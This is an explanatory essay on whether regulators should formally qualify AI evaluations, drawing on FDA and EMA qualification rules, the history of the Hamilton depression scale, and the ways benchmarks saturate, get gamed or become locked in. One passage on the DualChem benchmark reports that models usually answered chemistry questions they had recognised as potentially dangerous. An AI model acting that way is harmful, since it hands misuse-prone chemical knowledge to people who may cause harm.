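# Would officially qualified AI evaluations become obsolete or gameable and still stay in force?

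## What it means for a regulator to qualify a measure

In drug regulation, qualification is a regulator's public finding that anyone may rely on a particular measuring tool for a stated purpose. A company that uses a qualified tool for that purpose does not have to prove again that the tool works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs such a programme under a 2016 law. People who work on AI policy have suggested something similar for tests of AI systems. A public body would examine a test and publish its finding, and developers, buyers and officials could then use the results without each vetting the test themselves. But AI tests become outdated quickly. A test that deserved its approval might keep its official status long after it had stopped providing much information, and people disagree about how likely that is.

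### Endpoints, biomarkers and clinical outcome assessments

A clinical trial's endpoint is the outcome researchers use to judge whether a treatment works. For a pill meant to prevent strokes, an obvious endpoint is the number of patients who have a stroke within five years.

A biomarker is a measured biological characteristic, such as blood pressure, that doctors or researchers use as a sign of disease, harm or response to treatment. A clinical outcome assessment measures how a patient feels or functions, as when a nurse asks someone with a bad knee to rate the pain from zero to ten. The FDA's guidance *Qualification Process for Drug Development Tools* (2020) also includes in this category reports by clinicians and other observers, and performance tests such as a timed walk.

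An endpoint is a role that either kind of measurement can fill. A biomarker used this way is called a surrogate endpoint, and it predicts a benefit to the patient without measuring that benefit directly. Under US law, a surrogate that is known to predict benefit can support ordinary approval of a drug, and one that is only reasonably likely to predict it can support accelerated approval. The trial of the stroke pill might therefore track blood pressure for some months instead of strokes for five years. This saves years, but the pill might lower blood pressure without preventing any strokes.

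### Qualification under section 507

In December 2016, Congress added section 507 to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which gave a legal basis to a programme the FDA had already run for years. The agency can qualify what the law terms a "drug development tool". *Qualification of drug development tools* (2016), in the US Code, defines this as a biomarker, a clinical outcome assessment, or any other method, material or measure that the government decides will aid drug development and review. The FDA has used that last category to admit animal models for drugs whose evidence of effectiveness comes from animal studies.

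Qualification is voluntary. On its *Drug Development Tool (DDT) qualification process* web page, the FDA presents qualification as an option for tools that several drug programmes could use, since it can save them from duplicating one another's work.

Qualification applies only within a context of use, the stated circumstances in which people may rely on the tool. The FDA describes this context as a boundary around the uses that the data supported at the time of the decision. Suppose the agency had qualified a six-minute walking test for adults with heart failure. A company studying children with a muscle disease could not rely on that qualification, even if it ran the identical test.

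Within the context of use for which the tool is qualified, anyone may use it to support a drug's approval or investigational use, including a direct competitor of whoever got it qualified. The law also requires the FDA to publish the submissions, including their data, and summaries of its own reviews.

A company can instead persuade the FDA reviewers handling its application to accept a measure that the agency has not qualified, or has qualified only for another purpose. Their agreement covers only that application and does not qualify the measure.

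Getting a tool qualified takes three submissions. The requestor, often a consortium of companies and academics, first sends a letter of intent that describes the tool, the need for it and the proposed context of use. The requestor then submits a qualification plan that sets out the existing data, the gaps in them and the studies that would fill those gaps. The last submission is a full package of results, which the FDA judges on scientific merit. The FDA aims to review the three submissions within three, six and ten months respectively, a total of nineteen months, not counting the initial check for completeness or the time the requestor spends running studies. After qualifying a tool, the FDA can still modify its decision or withdraw the qualification, which is called rescission.

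Under the statute, qualifying a measure does not change the standards of evidence for approving a drug. A drug can do badly on a qualified measure, and the FDA does not have to approve a drug because it does well on one. Qualifying a biomarker also does not limit companies to one laboratory method. A company that measures the same characteristic another way can show the FDA that its method performs about as well.

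The FDA runs a parallel programme for medical devices. According to its page *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)*, companies can be sure that the FDA will accept a qualified tool, with no need to reconfirm its suitability within the same context of use.

### Carrying the idea over to AI

An AI evaluation is a defined test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and a score. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either good or harmful ends. The company Scale AI released it in October 2026, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it. Scale ran about 30 leading models on the questions. They were right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Scale also found that models usually answered questions they had recognised as potentially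 dangerous.

Other evaluations look less like exams. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account by the UK's AI Security Institute from before February 2025, describes tasks in which AI agents try to find a hidden "flag" inside a target computer system, long sessions in which experts probe a model, and human uplift studies, which compare people who have a model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Uplift studies come closest to measuring what officials worry about, but they are slow and expensive. The institute therefore used automated question sets as a first screen. It hoped that their results would correlate with those of the fuller studies, and warned against drawing strong claims from the question sets alone. The question sets stand in for uplift studies roughly as blood pressure stands in for strokes in medicine.

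To qualify an AI evaluation, a public body would have to find that a result on it supports a specific conclusion about a system in stated circumstances, and let anyone rely on that finding. Much would depend on the context of use. It might specify language models tested with their safeguards switched off, and allow only the conclusion that a model with a low score gives a chemistry novice little help beyond what a search engine offers. The developer could then skip the full human study. The same score would not support any conclusion about a model connected to laboratory software.

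Qualifying an AI evaluation would be a finding about the test and would leave open whether any given model is safe. The AI Security Institute thought the science was too immature for independent evaluations to certify systems as safe. Qualifying an evaluation requires less than certifying a system, but perhaps not much less, because somebody still has to show that the score means what its users take it to mean.

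The comparison with drugs is also weaker where no one needs permission to release an AI model. Qualification is voluntary, but a company needs approval before it can sell a new drug, so a measure that the FDA will accept in advance is worth money. Without a similar requirement for AI models, the value of a qualified evaluation would have to come from something else, such as a buyer's contract or a duty to publish test results.

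### Official AI testing at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, no American, British or EU authority appears to have qualified an evaluation of general-purpose AI models in this sense. It is less clear whether any authority in China or elsewhere has. Several governments do test models or help build the tests.

The nearest American case is President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross that threshold. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Nothing in that part of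 the order authorises a compulsory licence.

This is official testing with consequences, but it lacks almost everything that defines qualification. Outsiders cannot adopt a benchmark they are not allowed to see, and they have no published context of use to check it against. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, and that nobody outside could catch an error. The White House finalised the voluntary framework around the benchmark in August, but had not released even that when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

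The civilian side of the US government is more open and claims less for its tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the centre that worked with Scale on DualChem, and Scale's head of policy described that benchmark as one more tool for officials, who would still make the policy decisions. In May NIST (2026) announced expanded agreements under which developers hand over models for testing, often with safeguards reduced or removed. In July NIST (2026) launched a programme that runs volunteers' models on hidden data and publishes a leaderboard, but its road map does not provide for a regulator to rely on the scores. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft which NIST released in August, offers organisations a four-stage method for building their own tests instead of a single approved test.

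Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed a way for the EU to identify models with "high-impact capabilities" under its AI Act. A group of experts would oversee the choice of benchmarks, and the approach would need updating every six months. That is close to an official list of tests with an expiry date, but it came from outside researchers and was not a decision of the European Commission. In Britain, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported in December. He argued that rules made by Britain alone could cut the country off from technology developed abroad.

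Demand for common tests still exists. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that eleven jurisdictions have set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies. It argues that standardised evaluations would lower the cost of working across borders, whether or not countries made them compulsory. The FDA makes much the same case for qualifying drug tools.

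### Four ways for a test to fail

Critics of official tests often say that a test would become "obsolete". The word covers at least four different troubles.

A test is overtaken when somebody builds a better one, even if the old test still works as well as it did when the regulator approved it.

A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between the systems tested. DualChem's best models score 67%, so it is some way from saturation.

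Gaming means raising a score without a matching improvement in what the test is meant to measure, whether or not anyone cheats. In *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA warns that a manufacturer who checks successive updates against the same test data can end up with a model that is overfitted to those data, meaning it does better on them than it would on new cases. The general principle, known as Goodhart's law, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

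Lock-in occurs when people keep using a measure after a better one exists, because switching takes too much money or effort, or because the rules name the old one. It comes from the people and rules around a test, so it can happen even when the test's questions are sound.

Suppose a regulator qualifies a set of 100 questions on whether medical chatbots recognise an emergency. Three years later, every chatbot on the market scores 98 or 99 because they have all become good at recognising emergencies. The test has saturated, but nobody has gamed it. Nobody has written a better test either, so keeping this one qualified doesn't block a better one. Whether saturation matters depends on the context of use. The test can no longer rank the leading chatbots, but it can still identify a poor new product that scores 70.

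Of the four, only lock-in depends on another, because a measure has to be overtaken before anyone can be stuck with it. A measure can be overtaken without being locked in, as would happen if a hospital published a better set of questions and the regulator adopted it within the month.

The remedies differ too. Harder questions relieve saturation but do little about gaming if developers can train on the new questions as easily as on the old. When the tool or its context of use changes, the regulator may need to re-qualify it, which means reviewing the altered version. It may also want a bridging study, which runs the old and new versions side by side so that people can translate results from one to the other. Neither step helps much against lock-in if another rule still specifies the old version.

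### Three views of official status

The people who most fear lock-in believe that official status makes a measure hard to change. Once a regulator approves a test, companies build their procedures around it, reviewers get used to it, and each year of results adds to the work of changing it. On this view, a mediocre AI test would do more harm with a government's approval than without it.

Defenders of formal qualification argue that measures become established with or without a regulator's approval. A measure used only out of habit may be harder to retire than a qualified one, they say, because it has no stated purpose, no public file of evidence and no authority with the power to withdraw it.

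The remaining view is that law should state only what developers have to achieve or disclose, and leave the choice of test to people who can change it quickly. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, comes close to this. It relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and on public bodies to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing the law, describes the dilemma behind this approach. Governments may entrench policies that do not work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed to serious risks if they wait.

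## The view that official measures outlive their usefulness

Depression research offers the clearest case for this view. Drug companies still test antidepressants with the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, which the psychiatrist Max Hamilton published in 1960, although researchers have criticised it for decades. The scale has a looser official standing than qualification. FDA's *Major Depressive Disorder* (2018), a draft guidance for companies, lists it as one of three scales that the agency has accepted as a trial's primary endpoint.

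### Seventeen items and one number

A clinician interviews a patient already diagnosed with depression, rates 17 items and adds up the ratings. *Resilience and Attachment in Patients with Major Depressive Disorder and Bipolar Disorder* lists eight items rated from 0 to 4: depressed mood, guilt, suicide, work and interests, slowed thought and movement, psychological anxiety, physical anxiety, and hypochondria. It lists nine rated from 0 to 2: trouble falling asleep, waking in the night, waking too early, agitation, stomach symptoms, general bodily symptoms such as tiredness, sexual or menstrual problems, weight loss, and poor insight into being ill.

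Those ranges add up to 50, although the same study gives the maximum as 52. *The effects of advanced factor analysis approaches on outcomes in randomised trials* (Doyle, Byrne and colleagues, 2023) also gives the maximum as 52, and counts a total of 7 or less as remission.

Someone who sleeps badly all night can get six points added to their Hamilton total from the three insomnia items, while the most severe depressed mood adds four. So a drug that only helped people sleep could, in principle, look like an antidepressant. Benzodiazepines did lower Hamilton scores in some studies, largely through the sleep and anxiety items, but this does not seem to have led regulators to license any sleeping pill for depression.

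### A slow rise

Nobody imposed Hamilton's scale on psychiatry. Hamilton, who worked at the University of Leeds, based it on 49 male patients. He later recalled that his colleagues were apathetic and that only one journal would take the paper. When Britain's Medical Research Council ran a large trial of depression treatments in the mid-1960s, it used its own list of 15 symptoms, even though Hamilton helped lead the trial. At the end of the 1970s, most trials that used his scale still reported at least one other scale too.

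The scale won out partly because it was quick and gave a single number. It also suited the early antidepressants, the tricyclics, which tended to calm people and help them sleep. Both effects lowered patients' scores. As results accumulated, the scale became more useful for comparing drugs. Companies with a newer class of antidepressants, the SSRIs, could compare their results with those of the tricyclics. The FDA and the World Health Organization endorsed the scale in the 1980s, when it was already widely used, so its rise owed little to official approval, though approval may have helped it later.

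### What the critics found

In 2004 a team led by R. Michael Bagby, of the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health in Toronto, called for the scale to be retired. The team had reviewed 70 studies of the 17-item version, all published between 1980 and 2003. According to Scientific American's *Replacing Hamilton*, part of the work was paid for by Eli Lilly, a drug company that sells antidepressants.

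The total score did fairly well in the review. Clinicians who rated the same patient usually reached similar totals, and the scale could tell depressed people from healthy ones. A pooled analysis of 19 studies had also found the scale more sensitive to change than the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire patients fill in themselves.

The individual items were much less reliable. In one study, clinicians agreed acceptably on only one item before treatment (trouble falling asleep) and only one after it (depressed mood). In another, agreement on the total was excellent (0.92, where 1 is perfect), but the trained raters disagreed with psychiatrists about loss of libido 90% of the time and about loss of energy every time. A total can look reliable when its items do not, because errors on different items partly cancel out. For this reason, Bagby's team accepted that unreliable items did not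 necessarily invalidate the scale.

Their more serious objections were to the items' content. Psychiatrists had revised the official criteria for major depression three times, while Hamilton's core items had stayed the same. The scale had no explicit question about feeling worthless or having poor concentration. Patients scored points for losing weight or sleeping too little, but not for gaining weight or sleeping too much, which are also symptoms of depression.

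Some items measured different symptoms at low and high scores. On the guilt item, a patient who reproached himself scored 1, and one who heard accusing voices scored 4. The second patient was probably more ill, but he may not have felt guiltier. The items were also weighted unevenly, so severe slowing of movement scored four points and equally severe agitation scored two.

The meaning of the total score was unclear. If the items all measured one thing, they should rise and fall together. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of items that do, had found between two and eight groups, depending on the sample. Two patients can therefore each improve by six points, one because she now sleeps through the night and the other because he has stopped thinking about suicide and gone back to work.

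Bagby's team argued that this made trials less sensitive. Items that don't change with treatment add noise, so companies need more patients to detect the same benefit, and a promising drug may appear not to work. They had some evidence for this from a pooled analysis of eight trials of fluoxetine (Prozac) with 1,658 patients, in which shorter versions of the scale built around core symptoms detected change better than the full 17-item version.

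Other researchers had already tried to repair the scale with the GRID-HAMD, which gave clinicians set questions and clearer scoring rules but kept all 17 items. Bagby's team thought this preserved most of the flaws. Items still mixed several symptoms, items known to work badly remained, the weights were still uneven, and nothing reflected newer definitions of depression.

The team could see why people would prefer a revision. It would keep a link with decades of earlier results, which they thought would probably make regulators more willing to accept it. They were guessing about regulators, and they cited no case of one turning down a better scale.

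Kenneth Evans, one of the main developers of the GRID-HAMD, told Scientific American that the criticisms were valid. By then he was leading a group that included representatives of 14 drug companies and was testing a replacement. Yet the FDA's 2018 list contained only the Hamilton scale, the 1979 Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), and a scale for children.

### The worst scale except for all the others

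*Why the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale Endures*, a 2005 letter to the journal that had published the review, argued that Hamilton wanted to record how ill a patient was, not to measure "major depression" as the diagnostic manuals define it. Anxiety belongs on such a scale, the letter argued, because it often flares up in depressive episodes, even if it doesn't help to diagnose them. The letter also called the manuals' definition a poor guide for a new scale, since it had no theory behind it and covered very different kinds of patient.

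The letter also defended the Hamilton scale's performance, saying it "may be the worst depression scale ever developed, except for all the others". It noted that the MADRS had been called more sensitive to change on the basis of a sample of 35 patients, while a much larger analysis had put the Hamilton scale slightly ahead.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The larger analysis was a conference poster. Its author also treated the shortened versions' failure to gain acceptance as a mark against them, but if lock-in is real, better versions would have failed to gain acceptance too.

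Still, the critics' case had a gap, which the letter pointed out. A measure isn't locked in until a better one exists, and in 2004 it was much easier to show that the Hamilton scale was flawed than that a particular rival was better. Bagby's team itself noted that nobody had used modern statistical methods to develop the two leading alternatives.

Later work has made the scale look worse without settling that question. Byrne, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the psychometric structure of the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression*, pooled data on 6,843 people from 20 antidepressant trials. They looked for a structure in half the data so they could test it on the other half. They found no usable structure in the scores from before treatment, and the models they found in the scores from after treatment had only four or five items. Scores were also not strictly comparable between men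 and women. They concluded that neither the full scale nor a shortened one was suitable for clinical trials.

In *The effects of advanced factor analysis approaches*, the plan for this research, Doyle and colleagues had warned that none of this might change what trials find. In their example, researchers had cut a 24-item questionnaire for people with chronic pain to 15 items, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.97.

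In *Applying advanced psychometric approaches yields differential randomized trial effect sizes*, Byrne, Boland and colleagues (2025) dropped the weak items from the same 20 depression trials in three different ways and recalculated how well the drugs had worked. One method made the effect 10% to 15% larger, another changed it by less than 3%, and the third made it 15% to 16% smaller.

Those differences would matter to a company planning a trial. The number of patients it needs varies roughly with the inverse square of the effect, so a 15% larger effect would cut the number by about a quarter, and a 16% smaller one would raise it by about 40%. But the three methods disagree even about whether the effect would be larger or smaller. Although there is strong evidence that the scale is badly built, there is much less evidence that it has led anyone to the wrong conclusion about a drug.

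### How much companies still use it

Companies have moved away from the Hamilton scale, though not very far. A conference poster by zu Eulenburg, Kott and colleagues, *Choosing the Appropriate Rating Scale for Patient Inclusion and Primary Endpoint Definition*, covers 110 industry trials that began in 2017 or later. The primary endpoint was the Hamilton scale in 23 of them and the MADRS in 87. More trials used the Hamilton scale to decide who could join. It was the only one of the two used for entry in 46 trials, 29 of which used the MADRS as the primary endpoint.

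The poster covers only trials that used one scale or the other, so it can't show how many companies chose something else. Among those trials, the choice of scale made no clear difference to whether a trial succeeded.

These figures count against the strongest version of the lock-in view, which holds that an established measure can hardly be replaced. They fit a milder version rather well, because most of these companies have switched from a 1960 scale to a 1979 one that the FDA had also already accepted.

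### Why switching is hard

Suppose a company has a new antidepressant and a new scale that it has good reason to think is better than Hamilton's. Several things discourage it from using the new scale.

A drug company that dropped the Hamilton scale would lose the comparison with past trials. Doctors will want to know how the drug compares with fluoxetine, and decades of evidence on older drugs are in Hamilton scores. Nobody can go back and interview the patients in those trials again. The company could use both scales in its trial, as a bridging study, but that takes extra time with every patient and shows only how the two scales compare for the drugs and patients in that trial.

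The continuity that makes people reluctant to switch is partly an illusion. *Standardizing the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale* (2001) reports that many versions of the scale were in circulation under the same name, and that researchers rarely made clear which one they had used. Around 1990, a team asked researchers for copies of the scale behind their published results, and only 4 of the 51 who replied had used a version that matched a published one.

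The company also needs clinicians to score patients in the same way across the many clinics in a large trial. Researchers have already built interview guides for the Hamilton scale and computerised versions of it, and many clinicians have practice with it. With a new scale, the company would have to start that work again, and its raters' early mistakes would add noise to the trial it most needs to succeed.

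Then the company has to decide how many patients to recruit, which requires a guess at how large an effect the scale will show. A common rule of thumb is that each group in a trial needs about 16 patients divided by the square of the effect size (the difference between drug and placebo, measured in standard deviations). If past trials suggest an effect of 0.3, the company needs about 180 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. On an unfamiliar scale, the same drug might show an effect of only 0.2. A trial with 180 patients per group would then have slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting the effect, and the company would have needed about 400 per group. If the company uses the Hamilton scale, it can base its guess on decades of results.

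Finally, companies may be reluctant to be the first to use a new measure. The FDA's draft guidance advises them to consult the agency before using a new primary endpoint in a late-stage trial, though it does not forbid one. It also puts the failure rate for trials of effective antidepressants at about 50%. If a trial fails on a new scale, nobody can easily tell whether the drug or the scale was at fault, and even after a success, people may ask why the company avoided the usual test. Companies have long worried that leaving out the Hamilton scale would look like a lack of confidence in the drug, even when regulators said they would accept any validated scale.

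The first company to use a new scale bears the costs of proving it, and its competitors can then use it for free. So each company might do best to wait for another to go first, even if all of them would prefer a better scale. Meanwhile, each new trial on an old scale adds to the results and experience that make it hard to replace.

Agencies are also slow to update official documents. The 2018 draft was meant to replace guidance from 1977, but the FDA still listed it as a draft in April 2026.

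The scale may also have affected which drugs companies developed. If they favoured compounds that lowered Hamilton scores in the way tricyclics did, they may have passed over drugs that worked differently. This is hard to test, because nobody knows what companies would have developed with another scale.

### Carrying the argument over to AI

Much of this argument comes from writing about AI benchmarks, mostly ones that no regulator has approved. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes how people use benchmarks to sort good or safe models from bad ones, and how some benchmarks become standards without anyone formally adopting them. Flaws in these benchmarks then mislead the public and businesses as well as specialists. The paper cites the EU AI Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as a case where measurement helps decide whether a high-risk system can go on the market.

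The closest match to the Hamilton story is in *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI companies have little reason to retire a test on which their models score well. A new test interrupts the leaderboard and casts doubt on past claims, and the people who built the old one have reputations and software to protect. Some benchmarks persist because of a famous result, and one of the paper's examples is ImageNet, a set of labelled pictures that became closely associated with AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model.

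But San Joaquin and colleagues blame this inertia partly on a lack of official involvement, since no regulator requires anyone to check whether a benchmark still works. They want public bodies such as the EU's AI Office to publish lists of benchmarks that people should stop using. Their argument supports the fear that poor AI tests will stay in use, but it gives little support to the idea that official approval would be the cause.

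*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives a reason why inertia could do more harm in AI than in medicine. In their model, a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best systems, and it becomes less informative once developers have seen it or trained towards it. A fixed benchmark therefore loses value as AI improves. The Hamilton scale does not have this problem, because depressed patients are no more skilled at it today than they were in 1960.

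Some of the obstacles to switching would be much smaller for AI, however. The clearest example is comparison with past results, because, as San Joaquin and colleagues point out, people can immediately run a new benchmark on the models tested on the old one. Doing the same in medicine would mean calling back every patient from every old trial in their original condition. Rerunning tests works only if somebody has kept the old model and will allow access to it. It also helps much less with human uplift studies, which need new volunteers each time and so are more like drug trials.

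Trained raters matter little when software marks the answers, but they matter more when experts spend days probing a model, because the experts must be trained in any new method and will apply it differently from one another for a while.

An AI developer can also try a new test privately on a few models before relying on it, whereas a drug company may have to wait until the end of a trial to learn how a new measure behaves. The difficulty of setting a cut-off would still carry over from drugs to AI. If officials decided that a model scoring below 20% on a set of chemistry questions needs no further study, that figure wouldn't apply to a different set of questions. Somebody would have to work out and defend a new one, just as a new depression scale needs its own definition of remission.

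The risk of being the first to drop an official measure probably carries over best to AI. A developer that dropped the expected safety test shortly before releasing a powerful model would look as if it had something to hide. To avoid that suspicion, it would keep reporting the old test, but it could easily add results from a new one because it wouldn't have to pick one in advance as the measure of success.

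Cheap retesting does not help when a contract or regulation specifies the old test. A developer might adopt a better test within a week and still have to run the old one for years. If the old test is automated, running it wastes some computing time but does little harm. The harm would be serious if officials kept accepting a good score on the old test as a reason to skip a harder study.

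## The view that formal qualification keeps measures replaceable

Defenders of formal qualification can point out that the Hamilton scale became the usual test of antidepressants before any regulator endorsed it. If the FDA had qualified the scale in 1980 for a stated purpose, critics would have had a file to examine and an office to send their objections to.

The argument rests on the limits placed on qualification in the United States. Qualification is voluntary, so a better measure can come into use while the old one is still qualified. It also covers only a stated context of use, so a scale that the FDA has qualified for choosing patients is not thereby qualified for judging whether the drug worked. Developers of a rival measure can see from the published evidence what they have to beat, and the FDA can later withdraw its decision.

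Measures used by custom have no such limits. For example, companies use the Hamilton scale both to choose patients and to judge drugs, and they don't need a public finding that it suits either purpose.

The rules allow companies and officials to change a tool, but also to keep a familiar one. So the argument depends on how easy the rules make such a change and whether anyone has made one.

### How the FDA can change or withdraw a qualification

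Under section 507(b)(3), as printed in the US Code, the FDA may rescind or modify a qualification if it decides that the tool is not appropriate for its context of use. New information that casts doubt on the original decision can justify either step. Whoever got the tool qualified can ask for a meeting before the change takes effect, and the FDA must publish the change on its website.

This ground for withdrawal covers some kinds of failure better than others. Suppose a similar rule applied to an AI evaluation that officials had qualified for ranking the most capable models. If every leading model scored 99%, the evaluation would no longer suit that purpose, and officials would have a clear reason to rescind its qualification. They would also have one if there were proof that developers had trained their models on the questions. But if somebody built a better evaluation, the old one might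 be just as appropriate as when officials qualified it. Section 507 does not mention a better tool as a reason for withdrawal, even though lock-in begins only once a better tool exists.

The section also leaves it to the FDA to decide whether to review a qualified tool again. A qualification has no expiry date, and the FDA has no duty to repeat its review after a certain number of years.

Under Part III.B of the FDA's 2020 guidance, the original requestor of a qualified tool can skip the letter of intent and start with a qualification plan when changing the tool itself, such as by altering the set of markers in a blood panel or adding long-term data on a symptom scale. To change the context of use, even the original requestor has to start again with a letter of intent.

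Anyone else can propose a change to the tool or its context of use, but must first submit a letter of intent with the reasons and supporting data. The original requestor can also transfer its rights to someone who wants to do the work. The guidance has no special procedure for a critic who wants a tool withdrawn but has no replacement to propose.

At the FDA's target review times of three, six and ten months for the three stages, a revision that goes through all its remaining stages would spend about sixteen months under review if it came from the original requestor and about nineteen if it came from an outsider. Any new studies would add to that time.

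*Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026), a white paper from the US advocacy organisation Friends of Cancer Research, reports that the FDA often overran its review targets by about three months for letters of intent and seven months for qualification plans. Requestors took a median of 32 months to submit a plan after the FDA had ruled on their letter of intent. At that pace, an outsider would wait roughly four years for a decision on the plan alone. These figures come from new biomarkers, and a revision might go faster because much of the evidence would already exist.

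If the outsider's version succeeds, the FDA can qualify it alongside the original tool or merge the two into one modified tool. Keeping both would disrupt companies' plans less, but a company with years of results on the old version would have little reason to switch. A merger would push companies towards the new version.

The FDA can also start a change itself. It intends to give a written summary of its reasons, and a committee of agency scientists and senior medical officers makes the decision.

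Trials already under way have no guaranteed protection. If a change to a qualification affects a trial, the FDA notifies the company, which should then discuss with its reviewers and the qualification staff what to do, if anything. If the FDA rescinded the qualification of a primary endpoint three years into a five-year trial, the company could not go back and give patients a new test at the start. Reviewers could still accept the result, because they can agree to an unqualified measure for a single application, but the company would have lost the assurance it had planned around. Officials who foresee this may hesitate to withdraw a tool that large trials depend on. They would have less reason to hesitate over an automated AI evaluation, because a replacement can be run quickly.

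The rules make it fairly easy to replace the laboratory method used to measure a qualified biomarker, because qualification does not tie companies to one method. Companies can switch to a newer blood test for the same protein once reviewers accept that it performs about as well as the old one, and nobody has to reopen the qualification.

An AI regulator could similarly qualify a quantity, such as how much a model helps a novice chemist, and let developers measure it with any set of questions whose results agree closely enough with those from an accepted set. This would be harder than with blood tests, because two tests for a protein measure the same molecule, while two sets of chemistry questions may not test the same skill.

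### Whether the FDA has ever withdrawn a tool

The FDA has to publish any rescission or modification, and web searches found no letter announcing one. Such a letter could still exist, because a general search might miss letters held in the agency's searchable database of projects. That database, described in FDA's *Status of Biomarker Qualification Submissions*, is the definitive record. The summary figures from the FDA (2026) have no line for modified or withdrawn tools.

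The FDA has had few qualified tools to withdraw. By 1 January 2026 it had qualified 20: eleven biomarkers, eight clinical outcome assessments and one animal model. Another 151 projects were in development. By the end of July, 22 tools were qualified and 160 projects were in development, according to the trade-press report *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* (Deo, 2026).

Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives* reports that eight of the eleven biomarkers went through the procedure that predated the 2016 law. Some may therefore have held their status for a decade or more. The FDA qualified the other three in the last two months of 2025.

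The lack of any known withdrawal is consistent with both sides of the argument. The FDA may have chosen a small number of tools carefully, so that none has needed withdrawing, or some may be outdated and nobody has withdrawn them yet. To find out which, we would need to identify a qualified tool that experts agree has been superseded and see how the FDA responded. Companies also make little use of some qualified tools. Friends of Cancer Research notes that qualified clinical outcome assessments rarely serve as primary endpoints. The programme's rules for withdrawal have therefore not been tested much.

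The FDA's limited resources are a reason to doubt that it would recheck old tools. Qualification has no dedicated funding, whereas drug companies pay fees that support the review of their applications. According to Pink Sheet, FDA representatives said at a December meeting that qualification projects were delayed when staff shortages made experts from other divisions unavailable. Rechecking an old tool would need some of the same experts and would compete with new tools, whose developers are waiting for an answer and will complain about delays.

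### Stride velocity in Duchenne muscular dystrophy

Better evidence comes from Europe, where regulators have revised their view of a qualified measure. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) qualifies a tool through an opinion of its human medicines committee, which consults the public before deciding.

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a childhood disease that weakens the muscles until patients can no longer walk. Most trials in patients who can still walk have used the six-minute walk test, which measures a child's walking on a single day in a clinic and depends partly on how hard the child tries.

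The newer measure is called stride velocity 95th centile. A child wears small motion sensors at home, at least one of them on an ankle. The sensors record the speed of each stride, and the score is the speed that only the fastest 5% of strides exceed. This is close to the child's top speed, though nobody has asked the child to hurry.

In EMA's *Qualification opinion on stride velocity 95th centile as a secondary endpoint* (2019), the committee accepted the measure as a secondary endpoint for patients aged five and over who could still walk. A secondary endpoint adds to the evidence in a trial but does not decide whether the trial succeeded.

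The evidence was promising but limited. In a motion-capture laboratory, the sensors measured the strides of eight healthy volunteers with an error below 2.5%. When 23 patients took the six-minute walk test, the sensors gave distances consistent with those physiotherapists recorded. Among the 45 patients with enough recordings at the start of the study to compare with older tests, the correlation with walking distance was 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match. The developer had followed only 31 patients for six months and 11 for a year.

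The committee also gave the developer a public list of what it would want before accepting stride velocity as a primary endpoint. It recommended more patients, longer follow-up, more data from healthy people and a better justification for the smallest change that would matter to a patient.

The developer returned with data on 125 patients, including the original 45, and 66 healthy children of similar ages. The median score was 1.56 metres per second in the patients and 2.71 in the healthy children. Among patients already on a stable dose of steroids, the score fell measurably within three months. Among 11 patients who were starting steroids, it rose over the first three and six months, as it should if the treatment was helping. In July 2023 the committee accepted the measure as a primary endpoint, in EMA's *Qualification Opinion for Stride velocity 95th centile as primary endpoint* (2023).

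*Evidentiary basis of the first regulatory qualification* (2024) reports that stride velocity detected the disease's progress after three months, while the traditional tests took nine. Companies could use that sensitivity to run shorter trials.

The committee still had doubts. The developer had surveyed 549 patients or caregivers and 52 health professionals, including some concerned with related muscle diseases. Respondents thought speed mattered, but they cared more about climbing stairs, avoiding falls and moving between seats without help. Changes in stride velocity also matched changes in the older tests rather poorly. The developer replied that the older tests were slower to detect a decline. The committee accepted this only in part, because the changes still did not match well after a year, when the older tests had detected a decline too.

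The developer proposed that a change in stride velocity of 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second was large enough to matter to patients. Its evidence came from a trial that had stopped early because the drug did not work. Only 12 patients in that trial had a doctor's rating of whether they had got better or worse. Among them, the change in stride velocity differed by just 0.07 metres per second between stable patients and those who had worsened, which is about the size of the measurement error. The committee did not consider the threshold justified. The 2024 paper still gives the same range as clinically meaningful.

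The committee was persuaded mainly by the new measure's link with the six-minute walk test. Patients who did well on one tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of about 0.66, and the committee treated the two as potentially interchangeable. This way of vetting is cautious, but it favours new measures that resemble the test they might replace. A measure of something patients value more, such as getting upstairs, might agree less well with walking distance and so be less likely to be accepted.

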